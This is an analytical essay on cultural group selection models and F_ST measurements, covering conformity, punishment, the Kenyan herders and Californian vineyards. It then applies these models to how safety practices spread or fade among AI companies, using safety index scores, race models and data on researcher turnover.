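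Migrants can adopt the habits of the group they join, though their genes stay the same, so migration need not erase cultural differences between groups. Theories of cultural group selection depend on these differences lasting long enough for groups with better norms to grow, attract members or be imitated at the expense of other groups.

### Conformity against migration

Mesoudi's first model adds conformity to Wright's island model. It starts with five large groups, each with a single habit that all its members follow and no other group has, so F_ST is 1. After each round of migration, everyone, including the migrants, looks at n randomly chosen members of their current group. With probability a, they adopt the most common habit among those n people, and otherwise they copy one of them at random.

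If a is 0, the differences vanish as they do for genes. Mesoudi's model leaves out genetic drift or anything like it, so nothing renews them. Even weak conformity can stop the decline:

| Share who move at each step | Steps until the differences are gone if a = 0 | F_ST that conformity maintains (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.35 if a = 0.02; 0.87 if a = 0.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.35 if a = 0.2 |
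| 30% | 10 | Below 1 even if a = 1 |

In the middle row, each group settles with about 67% of its members following its original habit and the rest split equally among the other four habits. Migration lowers the 67% to 63%. In random samples of five people, the original habit is then the most common one about 86% of the time (counting ties in proportion). People copy the most common habit in their sample a fifth of the time and copy at random otherwise, so the new share is 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 63%, or 67% again. If people always copied at random, the share would stay at 63% until the next round of migration lowered it further.

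F_ST depends mostly on how strong conformity is compared with migration. When a is twice the migration rate, F_ST is 0.35 in both the first and second rows.

The number of people each person observes also matters, because small samples often misrepresent which habit is most common. Suppose 50% of a group follow one habit, 30% a second and 20% a third. Someone who always adopts the most common habit among ten people will choose the first habit 71.5% of the time. With a sample of 100, this rises to 99%. At a migration rate of 30%, even the strongest conformity can't preserve differences between groups if people observe only three others. If more than half of the population moves at every step, larger samples can't preserve them either.

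Mesoudi represents people who learn only from those like themselves by assuming that a fraction r of people see only others who all follow the same habit. Conformity then has no minority to suppress among the people they see, so the effect of a is multiplied by 1 − r. If r is 0.5, an a of 0.4 has the same effect as an a of 0.2 without such sorting.

Every group starts out uniform and different from the others, so these results show which differences can survive migration but not how those differences arose.

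### Norms that people enforce

The habits in the first model make no difference to anyone's success. A costly practice is harder to preserve, because people who copy whoever does best will copy those who avoid the cost. Mesoudi's second model, in which defectors move into a cooperative group, therefore includes punishment. Let p be the share of cooperators in the group. Everyone gets the same benefit from cooperation, so only the losses differ:

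cooperator: c + u(1 − p)

defector: v p

Here c is the cost of cooperating, u is what a cooperator would pay to punish a group of defectors, and v is what a defector would lose in a group of cooperators. Cooperators do better if

p > (c + u)/(v + u)

Mesoudi mostly uses c = 0.2, u = 0.1 and v = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 50% cooperators. In a group with 90% cooperators, a cooperator loses 0.21 and a defector 0.45. With 30% cooperators, the losses are 0.27 and 0.15. Reducing v to 0.3 raises the threshold to 75%, and if v is below c, cooperators always lose more than defectors. The model leaves out people who cooperate but never punish, although whenever a group contains a defector, they would do better than cooperators who punish.

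Without punishment, as in the expression b V_B − c V_W, cooperators decline as a share of every mixed group. When defectors are punished, cooperators decline only where they are rare and increase where they are common. Either cooperation or defection can then persist within a group, and competition between groups determines which one spreads, a process called equilibrium selection.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, distinguishes three versions of the theory that often go by the same name. In the first, conformity leads people to adopt practices that harm their own interests. In the second, people follow the group's norms because others punish them if they don't. The third does not specify how groups stay different and assumes only that the advantages of cooperation in competition between groups outweigh its disadvantages within them. If groups stopped competing,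 cooperation would continue in the first two versions, because conformity or punishment sustains it within each group, but it would probably decline in the third.

Punishment can stabilise almost any norm, useful or not, if people also punish those who fail to punish. A lasting difference between groups is therefore not evidence that either group benefits from its norm.

### How far migrants adopt local values

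Mesoudi reviews surveys that compare migrants, their descendants and the local population. Few first-generation migrants adopt local values completely, but their children often move about halfway from their parents' values to local ones. In a study of 26 attitudes among migrant families in the United States, 13 had moved at least halfway by the second generation and 23 by the fourth.

Migrants' descendants adopt some local traits faster than others. Second-generation British Bangladeshis had moved about halfway towards local views on how far the group should come before the individual, but they differed little from their parents in religiosity and contact with family. Among Tongan Americans born in the United States, the estimated rate of change ranged from about zero for the custom of adopting a sibling's child to 0.87 for the ranking of family lines. In the American study, attitudes to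 trust changed more than family and moral values.

Trust and honesty matter most for cooperation. Mesoudi cites research by Dimant and colleagues, who found that immigration in general did not affect corruption in the receiving country. Immigration from highly corrupt countries raised it slightly, but the effect faded over time.

Mesoudi concludes that acculturation is easily strong enough to preserve differences at realistic migration rates, but calls the comparison with his model very loose. Surveys measure how far the average migrant has moved towards local values, whereas the model's parameter a is how strongly everyone, including locals, favours the majority. Migrants could move halfway towards local values without any conformity, for instance because a local habit is more beneficial or because their children learn it from teachers.

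The evidence for conformity is mixed. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* reports experiments in which most people conformed when they were unsure how to do a task. Smith finds little evidence of conformity in decisions about cooperation. In economic games, players tended to copy those who earned most, who were also the most selfish, so copying often reduced cooperation. Conformity may therefore be better at preserving habits whose benefits are hard to judge than habits with obvious drawbacks. Enforcement seems a more plausible explanation for why the latter persist.

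*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* reports that immigrants' values move less towards the majority's where more people from their own ethnic group live nearby, as its model of conformity within neighbourhoods would predict.

### Measurements of cultural F_ST

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. They took the cultural data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. According to Mesoudi, they found a mean cultural F_ST of 0.08, more than ten times the genetic value.

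Bell and colleagues also explained how groups can remain culturally different even when they differ little genetically, in a passage quoted in *Prosociality in large human groups more* (Bownds, 2009). If successful groups routinely absorb failed ones, the newcomers' genes mix with everyone else's, which keeps genetic F_ST low. But the newcomers learn the winners' customs, so the cultural differences between the remaining groups survive. Selection on culture can then be strong "precisely when genetic selection at the group level is weakest".

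Countries have laws, schools and borders that maintain their customs. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) studied four societies without central rulers, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya and compete for pasture and water. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans about 49 norms, on matters such as raiding, crime and family life. The last column of the table applies the earlier cost-benefit condition to these and other results.

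| Groups compared | Trait | F_ST | Net gain to the group must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries | Attitudes and beliefs | 0.08 on average | 11.5 times the cost |
| The four Kenyan ethnic groups | 49 norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 times the cost |
| Clans within an ethnic group, and territorial sections of the Turkana | 49 norms | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 to 16 times the cost |
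| 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Genes | 0.002 at most | At least 499 times the cost |

The clans require their members to marry outside the clan, and a woman who marries according to custom takes on her husband's social identity. Clans therefore exchange many members every generation, which may be one reason they differ so little.

These values are averages over many norms, but the condition for a particular practice depends on that practice's own F_ST. Mesoudi cites other measurements in which F_ST ranged from 0.008 to 0.612, depending on the attitude.

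Handley and Mathew also tested the prediction that, if competition between cultural groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should be more willing to help strangers from groups with similar norms. They presented 16 short scenarios, asking, for example, whether someone should share relief food with a hungry woman or trust a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money. When the F_ST between the two people's groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability of approving the cooperative act nearly halved. Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own. Differences in norms about raiding were a better predictor of unwillingness to cooperate than differences in any other kind of norm.

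The prediction could have failed, so this is better evidence than the differences alone. But distance and F_ST had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. The correlation was only 0.63 for raiding norms, which supports Handley and Mathew's view that distance is not the real cause. One exception was that the Rendille approved of cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although the other clan is culturally closer to them. Handley and Mathew suggest that the Rendille, who are fewer and militarily weaker, need the Samburu's friendship, and that their elders may have chosen this norm deliberately.

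Causation may also run the other way, since groups that trade and share pastures have more opportunity to copy each other. A survey taken at a single time can't rule this out.

Ross and Atkinson (2016) object in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure* that a sizeable F_ST doesn't show that distinct groups exist. Customs often change gradually with distance, as genes do. Suppose ten equal-sized villages lie along a road, and the share of people who follow a practice rises evenly from 5% in the first village to 95% in the last. If we call the first five villages one group and the last five another, the groups have 25% and 75% followers and an F_ST of 0.25. But the two villages on either side of the border have 45% and 55%, which gives an F_ST of 0.01. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, 0.01 is the relevant figure.

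People's stated norms may also differ from their behaviour. Smith cites the Mukogodo in Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. They probably borrowed the stated preference from higher-status neighbours. A survey of norms would therefore overstate how similarly the Mukogodo and these neighbours behave. Surveys could also understate the similarity between groups that profess different norms but behave alike.

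### Why the same F_ST can mean different prospects

The required gains in the table are based on fixed costs and benefits. Beheim and Bell consider this assumption unrealistic for most of social life, and they show that without it, groups with equal F_ST can have very different prospects for cooperation.

Take a stag hunt in which a stag hunter earns an amount equal to the share of stag hunters in the group, and a hare hunter always earns 0.6. If a share p of the whole population hunts stag, the average stag hunter lives in a group where the share is p + F_ST(1 − p). Stag hunting therefore spreads if

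p + F_ST(1 − p) > 0.6

| Share who hunt stag | F_ST | Average stag hunter earns | Stag hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.37 | Declines |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.65 | Spreads |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.55 | Declines |
| 57% | 0.1 | 0.61 | Spreads |

The first two populations have the same F_ST, but stag hunting spreads in one and declines in the other. The last population has the lowest F_ST, but stag hunting still spreads there because it is already common. Under the usual assumption of fixed costs and benefits, it wouldn't matter how common the practice was.

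A higher F_ST always helps stag hunting, but it hinders practices that complement each other, such as harpooning and steering in a whaling crew, which needs people to do both. Suppose each person earns an amount equal to the share of the crew in the other role, and only 20% of the population are harpooners. If every crew has the same mix (F_ST is 0), harpooners earn 0.6 more than helmsmen, and their number grows quickly. If F_ST is 0.5, they earn only 0.3 more. If F_ST is 1, each crew consists entirely of harpooners or entirely of helmsmen, so nobody earns anything and harpooners have no advantage.

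Differences between groups can also slow the spread of a better convention. Where people mainly need to do the same thing as their neighbours, a high F_ST may mean that some groups are stuck with a worse convention that works well enough among their own members.

F_ST values are also hard to compare between practices because, as Beheim and Bell note, F_ST between two groups can't be high if the practice is very rare or very common. If 10% of people in two equally large groups follow a practice, the groups differ most when 20% of one group and nobody in the other follows it, which gives an F_ST of only 0.11. A low value for a rare practice may therefore represent the largest difference possible.

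### Management practices in Californian vineyards

*Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management* (Hillis, Bell and colleagues, 2017) provides the measurements closest to business practice. It uses a survey in which 822 winegrowers in the Napa Valley, the Central Coast and Lodi reported which of 44 environmentally friendly practices they used. In a separate survey, 120 experts rated each practice's costs to the grower, benefits to the grower and benefit to the environment on scales from 1 to 7.

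For many of the practices, F_ST was so low that group selection could spread them only if the benefit to the group far exceeded the cost to the grower. A few differed enough between regions to spread even if the benefit was not much greater than the cost. Hillis and colleagues couldn't tell which practices had a large enough benefit relative to their cost, because ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 don't give meaningful ratios. A practice rated 6 for benefit and 3 for cost doesn't necessarily have a benefit twice its cost.

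Group selection isn't needed to explain some of the practices, because they pay for themselves. One of these, machine harvesting and pruning, differs strongly between regions. Lodi's vineyards are on average larger and flatter and produce cheaper wine, so machines are more useful there. The high F_ST for this practice probably reflects the land rather than what growers learned from each other.

Social learning can produce regional differences too. A few advisers, many from university extension services, reach a large number of growers. If advisers in different regions recommend different practices, growers become more alike within each region and less alike between regions. Regional marketing and certification schemes have a similar effect. Neither effect requires growers to prefer the majority's habits, as people do in Mesoudi's model.

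Hillis and colleagues looked for three ways in which successful groups might spread their practices:

| Route | Evidence among the winegrowers |
|---|---|
| Other groups copy them | Lodi's growers' association wrote a workbook for assessing one's own environmental impact, and other regional and state associations used it as a model |
| They outlast other groups | Wineries that fail lose their contracted growers, who go out of business or join more successful wineries |
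| They attract members | Growers often move to more successful wineries, but there is no direct evidence that they move to more successful regions |

The last two rows describe movement between wineries, but Hillis and colleagues measured F_ST between regions. Their figures therefore don't show how much wineries differ or whether growers who change wineries make wineries more alike. The process in the first row doesn't require growers to move. It also illustrates how group selection can reduce the differences between groups that it depends on, since regions that adopt the same workbook differ less afterwards.

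The benefit to the group is also uncertain. The experts rated how much each practice helps the environment, but a practice spreads through competition only if it helps a winery or region succeed. Some prominent wineries buy only certified grapes, which gives their growers a reason to adopt the practices. But Hillis and colleagues say it isn't clear whether sustainably produced wine sells for more.

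They conclude that the pattern is consistent with cultural group selection but doesn't show that it is happening. The growers reported their practices only once, so the data can't show whether any practice was spreading, let alone why. A proper test would follow adoption over several years, measure how much each practice burdens growers and benefits their group, and check whether the groups that use it more do better as a result.

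## Whether the models apply to AI companies

Wineries that compete for growers are about as close as research on cultural group selection has come to firms. AI companies also compete, exchange staff and copy one another, so the same models might describe how safety practices spread or disappear among them. This is an analogy, because Wright, Rogers and the other modellers were thinking of animals, genes and customs. It pairs the terms as follows:

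| In the models | Among AI companies |
|---|---|
| Group | A company |
| Member of a group | A team or project |
| Costly practice | A safety practice, such as testing, monitoring, access limits or filtering of training data |
| Migrants | Researchers who change jobs, model weights that leak, methods that other companies copy |
| Success of a group | Growth in money, computing power, staff and users |
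| c | What a careful team loses to careless teams in the same company |
| b | The difference in growth between a company of careful teams and a company of careless ones |

A team that spends a month testing its AI model may launch later than another team at the same company, and lose computing time and promotions to it. This loss is c in the group selection models, and nobody appears to have measured it inside an AI company.

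The analogy fits habits that teams choose for themselves better than rules that managers impose. If a chief executive orders every team to test for dangerous abilities, V_W for that practice drops to zero. That makes c irrelevant, and a recruit from a careless company has to follow the rule too. But the chief executive can also quickly abolish the practice.

Copying also differs from migration, because a company that publishes a safety method still has it, while a company loses a researcher who changes jobs. Copying can therefore raise the overall share of careful teams, which is constant in the formulas for mixing.

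For selection among companies to spread a practice, a growing company's new teams must also adopt it. If a careful company doubles its staff and the new teams ignore its habits, its success does little for safety. Wade and Griesemer could measure how much of a beetle group's advantage reappeared in its offspring groups, but there seems to be no comparable figure for companies.

Movement between companies can undermine group selection in favour of safety only if such selection exists. For it to exist, companies must differ in their safety practices, the differences must last long enough to affect how much the companies grow, and safer companies must do better because they are safer.

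### How much companies differ

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has an outside panel of experts grade the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies. The July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven, the December edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) eight, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, nine. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, the value of an A+. Six companies appear in all four editions:

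| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
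| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The other three companies in the latest edition are Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places every time. The six companies' scores in December 2024 and July 2026 correlate at 0.84, and their standard deviation grew by nearly half over that period. If the scores measure safety practice, the companies differ in it, and any staff and methods that moved between them in those 19 months did not make them alike.

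Some of the changes are probably noise. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year. In December 2025, Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that the top performers had widened the gap. DeepSeek's temporary rise complicates that claim, because although the gap between third and fourth place had grown from 0.53 to 0.91, the range from first to last had shrunk from 2.27 to 1.69. The methods also change slightly between editions. The latest edition added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Each of the seven reviewers also decides how much weight to give each indicator.

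A larger problem is that the graders see mostly what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, can't verify companies' claims and can't assess what they spend on protecting model weights. It sends companies a survey to fill some of the gaps. The four companies that didn't answer in 2026, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores. xAI had answered in 2025, and its score fell by 0.52 when it stopped. The low scores may still be right, since reviewers also criticised xAI for gaps in its risk testing and for sexual images of minors that people had made with its Grok model. But a secretive company with good practices would also score badly, and the index wouldn't reveal the error.

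We also cannot calculate F_ST from the scores. Each company has only one score, so we cannot measure how much teams differ within a company (V_W) or tell whether the differences between companies are large compared with those inside them.

Written policies avoid this difficulty, because a company's policy either contains a clause or doesn't. All the variance then lies between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which of them include each of nine elements, among them these five:

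| Element | Policies that include it | Variance between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | 0 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 0.08 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 0.19 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 0.22 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 0.24 |

Competition between these twelve companies can't change how common the first element is, because they all have it. The same is true of a practice that no company follows. In the 2026 index, none of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, so none could show whether running such trials gives a company an advantage.

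A clause in a policy is only a promise, and METR's comparison omits companies without a policy. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have no policy. The graders attribute Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Similarly, machine harvesting in Lodi's vineyards probably reflected the land.

Companies can also change their promises quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. If we count all four clauses as gone, the number of policies with such a clause falls from eight to four, but the variance is still 0.22, because it is the same when one-third of policies have the clause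 as when two-thirds do. Differences between companies can therefore persist even as the companies that matter most abandon the practice.

### Whether competition rewards safety

Anthropic has the highest safety score and has grown enormously, but its customers may have chosen it for its safety or for the quality of its models. The Future of Life Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies racing hardest to build more capable AI, and these are also the four with the highest scores. Rich companies with strong models can afford large safety teams and attract more scrutiny, so success may raise their scores.

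(Price's equation doesn't distinguish these cases. If careful companies grow faster for any reason, the share of careful teams rises as they grow, provided that new teams adopt the company's habits. But if safety itself contributes nothing, the effect lasts only as long as the coincidence does.)

There is little direct evidence that anyone rewards safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that failures of AI agents could bring lawsuits, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. This is plausible, and it would make b positive for practices that prevent such failures, but it is an opinion about future risks rather than evidence of what customers have done. Staff don't clearly favour the higher-scoring companies either. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly resigned from both OpenAI and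 Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

Governments can punish a safety practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to investors. One large customer made b negative for this limit on access, whatever other customers thought of it.

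Companies seem to expect to fall behind if they slow down. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains why Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its safety policy. The company argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it would fall behind, which it thought would also be bad for safety. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research. A company has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is also in a good position to know. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group The Midas Project, finds more generally that commitments tend to give way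 when they conflict with releasing a model.

In the models, a company's growth depends on how careful it is relative to the others, w_i = 1 + b(p_i − p). When b is negative, a company that is more careful than average grows more slowly, but none loses growth if all are equally careful. This is why a company would make a pause conditional on its rivals doing the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of a pause, but none has offered to pause first.

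### Models in which racing punishes safety

Theorists have studied this penalty for a decade. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the advantage of finishing first can make it attractive to neglect safety, even though this makes a disaster more likely. Han and colleagues built a series of models on a similar idea, starting with *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, developers choose each round whether to take precautions, which cost money. Developers who skip them move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

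*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs. Two developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer also pays for its precautions. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
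| Safe developer earns | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 2.4 | 2.0 |

When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. The safe developer does better on average only if the unsafe one has more than a 75% chance of a setback. A prize for finishing first, which the faster developer wins, raises that threshold. If the prize is worth 15 per round, the threshold is 97%.

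The result changes if customers can recognise unsafe products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes that unsafe developers are sometimes found out, and that nobody then adopts their product. With the same numbers, but no setbacks or final prize, safety is the better strategy if customers find out unsafe developers more than 37.5% of the time and the safe rival gets the whole market whenever they do. Expert graders with a survey and months of research can't verify most of what AI companies report about themselves, so customers may not often reach that figure, except after public failures.

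Governments could also change the sign of b by penalising unsafe development. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises models in which sanctions on all unsafe developers reduce unsafe behaviour but can also suppress beneficial innovation. In these models, sanctioning only developers who had voluntarily committed to safety avoids suppressing innovation. However, the recent retreat from pause pledges suggests that companies could withdraw their commitments before such sanctions applied.

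Each developer in these models is a single player, with no separate teams inside it. The models therefore help us think about b, but not about c, which depends on competition between teams in the same company.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on people. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

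The experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance.

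Winners made more unsafe choices on average than losers did, which corresponds to a negative b, but the experimenters built this into the game by making unsafe development faster. Players' reactions to their opponents are more informative, because the rules didn't require them. If companies react the same way, when one retreats from a safety practice, others become more likely to do so too, and their practices become more alike even if no one changes jobs.

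None of this gives a value for b. It is probably negative for pausing when other companies do not and for refusing a large customer. It may be positive for practices that prevent failures customers would notice, and it could be positive or negative for much of what companies do in private.

### When mixing helps a practice that the market penalises

The sign matters because the usual argument against mixing depends on it. The change in one step is b V_B − c V_W, and V_B and V_W always add up to p(1 − p). Writing V_W as p(1 − p) − V_B gives

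Δp = (b + c)V_B − c p(1 − p)

If the overall share of careful teams is fixed, the only effect of mixing is to lower V_B. Mixing therefore harms the practice if b + c is positive and helps it if the sum is negative. The sum is negative when the market penalises careful companies by more than careful teams lose inside their companies.

We can check this with the two groups at 80% and 20%, now as two AI companies of equal size, with c still at 0.04. The table shows the change in the overall share of careful teams in one step, in percentage points:

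| b | No mixing | 20% of each company mixed | Complete mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.26 | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| −0.04 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.10 | −1.54 | −1.35 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the careful company grows 3% less than average and the careless one 3% more. Most careful teams work in the slower-growing company, so their practice becomes less common. Mixing moves some of these teams to the faster-growing company, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

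The sum b + c is what a team gains from having careful colleagues, before subtracting what it loses by being careful itself. If b is −0.02 and b + c is 0.02, for example, the market penalises careful companies, but mixing still does harm because teams benefit from careful colleagues. So evidence that competition punishes safety isn't enough to show that mixing is harmless. The penalty has to exceed c, which nobody has measured.

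When managers enforce a rule throughout a company, c is close to zero, so only the sign of b matters. A pledge to pause is one such rule. If a company that pauses alone loses ground to the others, differences between companies work against the pledge. A common rule that removed those differences would also remove the penalty for pausing.

### Too few companies for averages

Wright's island model has an unlimited number of groups, and Rogers's threshold for selective emigration assumes many. The AI industry has perhaps a dozen companies that matter, but the small number makes little difference to the effect of mixing itself. If each of nine equal companies replaces a fifth of its teams with a random sample from the other eight, its distance from the average shrinks by 22.5%, instead of the 20% in the formula.

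Chance is a much bigger problem. Companies grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as a good product or a lucky investment. Among thousands of groups, these effects roughly cancel out. Suppose that nine equal companies have a V_B of 0.09 and that their growth varies by a standard deviation of 30% for such reasons. Chance alone then typically moves the overall share of careful teams up or down by about 3.2 percentage points per step, while selection with a b of 0.10 contributes 0.9 points. With 1,000 companies, chance would typically move the share by only about 0.3 points.

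The same problem affects any attempt to estimate b from company records. Even if safety scores and growth were unrelated, nine companies would show a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. With so few companies, individual decisions also matter more. When one of nine equal companies adopts or abandons a practice for all its teams, the share of all teams using it changes by 11 percentage points, more than 40 times the gain from selection in the first row of the table.

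## Researchers who move between AI companies

In the models, the effect of migration depends on who moves, where they go and whether they keep their old habits. There are decent figures on how many researchers change AI companies, but much less evidence on why they move or what they bring with them.

### How many people move

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, measured how many of a company's recruits were still there after two years. In August 2026 the British firm Zeki Data compared arrivals and departures among 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Its figures appear in Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

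| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | – |

(Hires per departure are for 2025, except at DeepMind, where the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Growth is the average since 2022. Meta's retention figure covers the whole company.)

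DeepMind keeps 78% of its recruits for at least two years, so it loses about 12% of them per year. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition at about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies, though that includes long-serving staff, who tend to leave less often. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If both sets of figures apply to the same people, about 7% of DeepMind's staff move to one of these three rivals every year.

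In the island model, V_B shrinks by a factor of (1 − m)² per step, so we can calculate how long such a rate would take to halve it:

| Share of staff replaced from rivals each year | Years until V_B halves |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 |
| 7% | 4.8 |
| 15% | 2.1 |

The 7% is a rough guess. It combines two sources that cover different years and different kinds of staff. It also measures the share of staff who leave for rivals, while the model uses the share who arrive from rivals. Nobody seems to have published that share for any leading AI company.

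The flows of researchers between AI companies are also far from balanced, unlike those in Wright's model. SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

Recruits who don't come from rivals can also make AI companies more alike. To grow by 152% a year with 22 hires per departure, Anthropic has to hire about 159 researchers and engineers for every 100 it had at the start of the year, while it loses 7. Around 60% of these staff are therefore new at the end of the year, and the same calculation for OpenAI gives a similar figure. (Growth may have been slower than average recently, which would lower both figures.) Many of the new staff presumably come from universities and other technology companies. If both companies drew their recruits at random from the same pool, and the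 recruits kept their habits, V_B would fall by 84% in a year.

The Future of Life Institute's safety scores for AI companies have spread further apart instead of converging. Either the recruits are not a random sample of researchers, or they adopt local habits, or the scores depend mainly on decisions by a few managers whom the hiring hasn't replaced. The last explanation probably accounts for much of this, since the graders see mostly what companies publish. Teams could therefore mix a great deal without affecting the scores.

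### The law on changing jobs

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872, with narrow exceptions. Since 2024 it has also refused to recognise those signed elsewhere. British courts enforce them if they protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and go no further than is reasonable. DeepMind, whose main office is in London, bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2025). They receive their normal salary during that time but have no work to do.

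Such a delay reduces the migration rate only if it discourages people from moving. Otherwise, if the flow is steady, last year's leavers start their new jobs as this year's begin to wait. The delay does seem to discourage people. Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, and Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in a 2009 paper that its inventors then changed employers less often, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce them.

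California does protect trade secrets. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing the company, accusing it of extracting confidential information from job candidates. But a habit such as testing a model thoroughly before release isn't a secret, so a researcher can take it anywhere. Companies that can't keep people by contract try to keep them with money. Fortune reports bonuses of over $2 million, and additional equity of $20 million or more, for OpenAI staff who had considered leaving for a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist.

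### Moves that have little to do with safety

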